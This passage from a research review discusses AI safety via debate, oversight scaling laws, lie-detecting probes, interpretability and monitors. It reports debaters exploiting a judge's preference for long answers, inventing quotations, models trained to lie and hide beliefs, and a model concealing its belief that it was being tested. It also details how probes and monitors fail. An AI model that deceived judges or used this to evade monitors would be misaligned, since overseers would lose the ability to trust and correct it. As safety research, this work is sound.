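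Bob could also exploit the judge's preference for long responses. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Their limit of up to 150 words worked, but it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the lost accuracy. The debates were often dishonest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, Alice's first answers, which are what developers would keep, improved.

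Training also overcame instructions to give wrong answers. Alice followed them at first, sometimes openly, but eventually solved the problems as well as under normal instructions. This is a mild test of misalignment, because a model may abandon an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned.

The results depend on the setting. Kenton and colleagues contrast them with results from concurrent training on easier mathematics problems, where answers also became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They did not test tasks without clear right answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

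Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) studied this without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and the research group simulated stronger training by choosing more selectively among them. On programming and formal mathematics, choosing the answers a weak judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic made accuracy fall less, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain.

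In Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. One possible reason is that training lets Alice discover a trick that works on many questions, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's method selects answers one question at a time, so it can't show a model learning such a trick. The group's main tests used only 28 questions, with the debaters' reasoning turned off. The group thought stronger optimisation might reveal a benefit from improving the critic.

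### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A difference in ratings gives an expected chance of winning:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

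An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. A model that is better in general may have a larger advantage in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues therefore took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and calculated separate ratings for each oversight game.

In debate, the overseer is the judge and its opponents are the debaters. On three of four sets of questions, models with greater general capability were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This may be because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one.

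From these patterns, the researchers estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen system was 400 points stronger in general ability. For three other games, including finding hidden backdoors in code, the estimates ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. The estimates were lower for even stronger systems. They allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to work, so two stages that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time.

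The 51.7% figure for debate depends on several simplifications. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect people's preferences as well as ability, and the calculation assumes that simple trends continue. The experiment also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even if the figure is accurate, debate would fail almost half the time, so it could only be one of several safeguards.

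### The difficulty of simulating a superhuman debater

According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that experiments have to imitate a gap between people and AI systems that do not yet exist. Hiding a text from the judge only gives the debaters more knowledge, whereas a superhuman AI would probably also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. A weaker model as the judge captures more of this difference, but it may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between two language models may also differ from the gap between an AI and a person. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, for example, the judge and the debaters had similar designs and training.

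Choosing a task is also difficult, because it must be hard enough for debate to improve much on ordinary human ratings, but not so hard that current models debate it too poorly for training to get started. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, which makes experiments with people necessary.

These problems make it hard to predict how debate would work with much stronger AI, but researchers don't need a superhuman debater to study flaws that can't be located.

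### Testing for flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano had already seen obfuscated arguments in the human debates they ran. They took their physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics* and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, as described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Most later studies tested only whether debate beat some baseline, which is a lower standard.

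The physics debates also showed why sound arguments are hard to accept. In two partly completed examples, each honest argument already had 20 to 30 claims. In one of them, the debaters gave probabilities of roughly 100% and 96% for the final claim they disagreed about most. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

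Neither the QuALITY studies nor Google DeepMind's training experiments tested for flaws that debaters cannot locate. In the closest result from the training experiments, Bob learned from the correct answers and became fairly good at judging whether Alice's solutions were right, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would have the same difficulty. But Kenton and colleagues suspected that Bob learned slowly because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade, and the experiment did not show whether Bob could find the errors.

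In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover split its claim into barely related parts, and the estimator gave each part a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in training. Their evidence can't distinguish this explanation from the models' limited ability, since a prover that can't write coherent sub-claims is unlikely to play the game well. They also kept the debates short, didn't include a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the protocol would work with capable debaters.

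A direct test would need false arguments whose faulty step the researchers know but the debaters can't find. Researchers could adapt the prime number example that Leike discussed by multiplying two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, so that only the researchers knew which range of possible divisors contained the smaller prime.

Bob could still win by explaining a quick test for primes, so researchers would also need topics with no such shortcut. They would have to confirm that Bob knows the conclusion is false and can't find the error even with plenty of time. Otherwise, they might only be measuring carelessness or poor explanations, which better training could fix.

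The researchers could then repeat each debate after telling Bob which step is false. If the judge does much better the second time, the difference shows how much Bob's inability to find the flaw hurt the judge's performance. The judge should also see sound arguments of the same length and style, so that rejecting every long argument doesn't earn a good score.

A further experiment would train Alice on the judge's verdicts and measure whether she produces more obfuscated arguments over time. Guan and Hou propose testing for obfuscation last, after researchers have achieved stable training and reliable verdicts on simple claims.

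## Whether interpretability and monitoring can catch what debate misses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each proposed interpretability, monitoring or both as a check on training. These make up for debate's weakness only if they catch the cases that debate misses.

### What the debater knows

Suppose Alice, an AI model, argues in 200 steps that a new training method is safe. The method is unsafe, and step 137 is false. Her opponent, Bob, is a copy of the same model, so he probably has the same knowledge.

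| What Alice knows | What Bob can do | What a tool that reads Alice's beliefs could show |
|---|---|---|
| Step 137 is false | Point to the step | She disbelieves the step and the conclusion |
| The method is unsafe, but not which step is false | Object that there must be an error somewhere | She disbelieves the conclusion |
| Neither | Nothing, if he shares her belief | Nothing, because she is sincere |

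If Alice knows which step is false, the tool is only a backup in case Bob fails to object. It is most valuable when she knows that the method is unsafe but not which step is false, because the company could then reject the method without finding that step.

This argument rests on what such tools measure, not on an experimental result, but parts of it have support. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false when making it. By that definition, a perfect lie detector would not flag sincere errors. None of the remedies that Shah and colleagues suggest for such errors involves reading the model's beliefs. They include testing, gradual release, making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, and automatically checking the safety of its actions.

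The boundaries between the three cases are less clear in practice. A debater might be 70% sure that a conclusion is false, and someone would have to decide how much doubt makes arguing for it a lie. Shah and colleagues also use "know" broadly enough to cover a bias the model has learned as an instinct. A tool that looks for explicit disbelief might miss such a bias.

Training can also change what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still know that the claim is false, but it may also have come to believe it, or have learned to repeat it as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Similarly, if Alice wins thousands of debates by defending unsafe methods,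 she may stop representing them as unsafe, and a tool that would have caught her early in training would then find nothing.

### Lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

Most tools for reading a model's beliefs are probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and predict something about the text, such as whether the model believes it. Researchers train probes on examples whose answers they know. They have no such examples for the hardest questions, so a probe for debates would have to learn from easy facts and still work on the conclusions of long arguments.

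Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of which are probes. One probe reads the model's activations while the model gives its answer, and the other reads them while the model replies to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the answer. The fourth is an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning.

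The researchers first used prompts to make 31 open-weight models lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as one model's belief that its user was female. That model chose feminine endings for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when the user asked directly. To make sure these were real lies, the researchers kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

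The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt caused | Lies that training caused |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AI judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The first probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers. It scored 0.75 on a measure of how well it ranked lies above honest answers, regardless of the threshold for raising an alarm (0.5 is again chance). So part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chatbot answers. A company would also struggle to set the threshold,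 since it would have few confirmed examples of the lies it most wanted to catch.

Errors in setting the threshold can also make a detector look much better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73% of lies.

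They consider a weak hope for lie detectors plausible and a strong one well out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of many tools that help auditors find bad behaviour. The strong hope is that it will let a developer claim with, for instance, at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

On GLM 5.1, a capable open-weight model, the best detector that did not read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. Suppose a company holds 1,000 debates, the winner lies in 10 of them, and a detector is right 91% of the time about both lies and honest answers. It would flag about nine of the lies and 89 honest answers. The company would then have to tell the lies from the honest answers, and checking the steps of the arguments will not separate them if the arguments are obfuscated. The company could discard all 98 debates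 and keep the other 902, but results on trained lies suggest that a detector would catch far fewer than nine of the lies.

### Probes that follow something other than truth

The true and false statements used to train a probe usually differ in other ways too. The true ones may also be the ones that the model's instructions called for, or the ones the model found most likely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which truth conflicts with these other features.

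One test asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but has the wrong brackets, while "[11]" is wrong but follows the instruction. The researchers measured how often a probe rates a true answer above a false one. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they usually rated false answers that followed the instruction as more honest than true answers that didn't. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but zero on another, where the model played a character who privately held a false belief.

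The researchers also had three models play 15 characters with false views, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 on Llama when the false answers came from a character and the true ones from the ordinary assistant. Its score fell to 0.33 when both kinds of answer followed the same character's instructions, apparently because it had been responding largely to the instructions.

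A debater also plays a role, and in some versions of debate the developers tell each side which answer to defend. A debater assigned a false answer is being obedient when it argues for that answer. A probe that measures obedience could therefore rate Alice as most honest when she is trying her hardest to defend a falsehood.

von Klinski and colleagues improved matters by changing the training examples. They added questions where the instructions told the model to answer wrongly, so that a probe could no longer use obedience as a substitute for truth. Their new probe scored 0.98 on answers that shared a character's instructions and made no errors on the three tests of misleading features. They had designed its training data with those features in mind, however, and others probably remain. On the model Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17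 on the characters' answers, so something else must have misled it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a model that learned to answer falsely because its training rewarded false answers, and finds that the model still held the truth in a form that probes could read. A probe trained only on contexts where the model complied and told the truth scored near zero, because it followed the answer that the context prescribed. The researchers then varied at random which output stood for which answer, and trained probes on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts. These probes separated true from false perfectly on trials where the model always answered falsely.

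That result counts against the worry that a debater rewarded for lying would soon come to believe its own lies. But the perfect probes needed deceptive examples for which the researchers knew the true answers, and most such studies use short factual questions. A debater that suspects a 200-step argument reaches a false conclusion may represent that suspicion much more faintly than it represents the sum of 7 and 6. Researchers could check this with the test based on secret primes, by seeing whether a probe detects doubt when Alice says the number is prime.

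### From explaining networks to reading them

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that people may learn less in future from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

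One alternative is to translate internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to put useful information into its description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

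An investigator could use such a tool on an obfuscated argument by reading the description at the point where Alice states her conclusion. If the description mentions that the conclusion is doubtful, the investigator has grounds for rejecting the argument without finding the error. The tool can also be trained without a collection of known lies, which avoids some of the problems with probes. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being truthful or complete, so a description that mentions no doubt is weak evidence of honesty.

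Lindsey reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible, and that Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Other methods are at an earlier stage. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved way to read the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning, but called the result preliminary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a model's individual neurons could help auditors uncover hidden behaviour, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

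In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could work on directly, measuring their progress with experiments. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reported that Nanda saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

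Nanda still thinks the tools are worth having. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". On this view, a company could reject an argument if a tool showed that Alice disbelieved it, but could not approve one just because the tool found no sign of disbelief. Nanda also doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

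Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone would still have to work out from those neurons whether Alice believes a particular conclusion.

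### What a monitor can observe

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers more evidence than a debate judge sees. A monitor can notice that an AI has tried to change a file it had no reason to touch, whatever argument the AI gives. It may also catch the consequences of a sincere error. If a company adopts an unsafe training method that Alice honestly recommended, the resulting model may behave badly in ways a monitor can see.

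A monitor that only reads the 200-step argument has no such advantage. It faces the judge's original problem, usually with less computing power.

A monitor trained on debate judges' verdicts can also repeat the judges' mistakes. Suppose a company trains one on 10,000 past cases, using those verdicts as labels. Of the 100 cases that were harmful, the judges labeled 80 correctly but accepted obfuscated arguments in the other 20 and labeled them safe. A monitor that reproduces the labels perfectly will miss those 20 and similar cases in future. If the company tests the monitor against other verdicts by the same judges, the monitor will appear to make no mistakes.

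Random errors would do less damage. If the judges had mislabelled 20 harmful cases by chance, most similar cases would still have the right label, and the monitor could learn the correct rule from them. But obfuscated arguments have features in common, so a monitor trained on the judges' labels can learn that arguments with those features are safe. A strong monitor might still avoid repeating the judges' mistakes, as OpenAI hoped in its research on weak-to-strong generalisation, but those experiments don't guarantee that it would.

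Monitors can also track a model's internal activations. Anthropic thought this promising because the activations correspond to the model's own reasoning and are difficult for the model to control. But developers often have to train such monitors on artificial examples of bad behaviour, and Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the monitors would not detect real cases.

Anthropic also suggests anomaly detection, which looks for unusual computation and so does not require examples of what is harmful. It might flag the first obfuscated arguments a model produces, but if training had already rewarded many of them, they would no longer be unusual.

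### Three safeguards and a shared blind spot

Suppose a company combines debate, a probe and a monitor, and each misses 10% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, 1 in 1,000 harmful cases will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same cases, 1 in 10 will, the same as with any one of them alone.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

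Real safeguards probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the share of cases that each safeguard misses, *s* is the share that all three are certain to miss, and their other failures are independent, then:

share that gets past all three = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) ÷ (1 − s))³

The next table applies this to 10,000 harmful cases.

| Cases each safeguard misses | Cases all three are certain to miss | Cases that get past all three |
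|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 501 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even a small shared blind spot accounts for nearly all the failures. If three safeguards all miss the same 500 cases, adding a fourth with the same blind spot reduces the total number of failures only from 501 to 500. Adding an independent check that misses half of all cases would reduce it to about 250. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research should often favour methods that fail in different circumstances from the rest, even if those methods fail more often.

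Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven general failure modes. Debate seemed to complement representation engineering well, which finds the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and uses it to change a model's behaviour. For example, debate depends on evaluation being easier than generation, and representation engineering does not. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their seven failure modes do not include obfuscated arguments. They also say debate can expose a deceptive model, citing theorems about doubly-efficient debate, but those theorems apply only if the AI writes out its whole argument. When an argument is too long to write out, a company using both methods would depend much more on evidence from inside the model. Dung and Mai warn that if a model becomes deceptive early in training, that evidence might be misleading too.

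The companies' plans contain links of both kinds.

| Link between safeguards | What they share | Likely result with an obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: AI critics help train the AI researcher, then help people review its work | The critics | Both stages miss the flaw |
| OpenAI, 2023: the model generalises from its evaluators' verdicts | The verdicts | The model may repeat the error or outgrow it |
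| Anthropic, 2023: interpretability checks a model trained with oversight | Little, unless the company also trains on what the tools find | The check may reveal that the model disbelieves its conclusion |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: monitors refer doubtful cases to debate | The debate judge | The judge may accept the argument again |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: access restrictions limit a model trained with debate | Little | The restrictions limit what the model can do, but people may still follow its advice |

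If Google DeepMind also trained its monitors on debate verdicts, a flaw that debate judges regularly miss could get past training, the monitors and any later debate. Interpretability is the most promising way to avoid this reliance on the judges, because a tool that detects when a debater doesn't believe its own claim works even if the judge is wrong. The tool stays independent only while the company keeps its findings out of training. If both debaters believe a false conclusion, debate and belief-reading tools would both miss the error, and only evidence from outside the model, such as a trial of the training method, could expose it.

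A company could measure how far its safeguards overlap by running all three on the same 1,000 made-up harmful cases and counting how many get past every one. If each safeguard misses 100, a joint total near 1 would suggest that they fail independently, while a total near 100 would mean that the three together catch barely more than any one alone. The cases would have to include obfuscated arguments whose conclusions the developers know to be false. Otherwise, the safeguards could appear independent while this blind spot went undetected.
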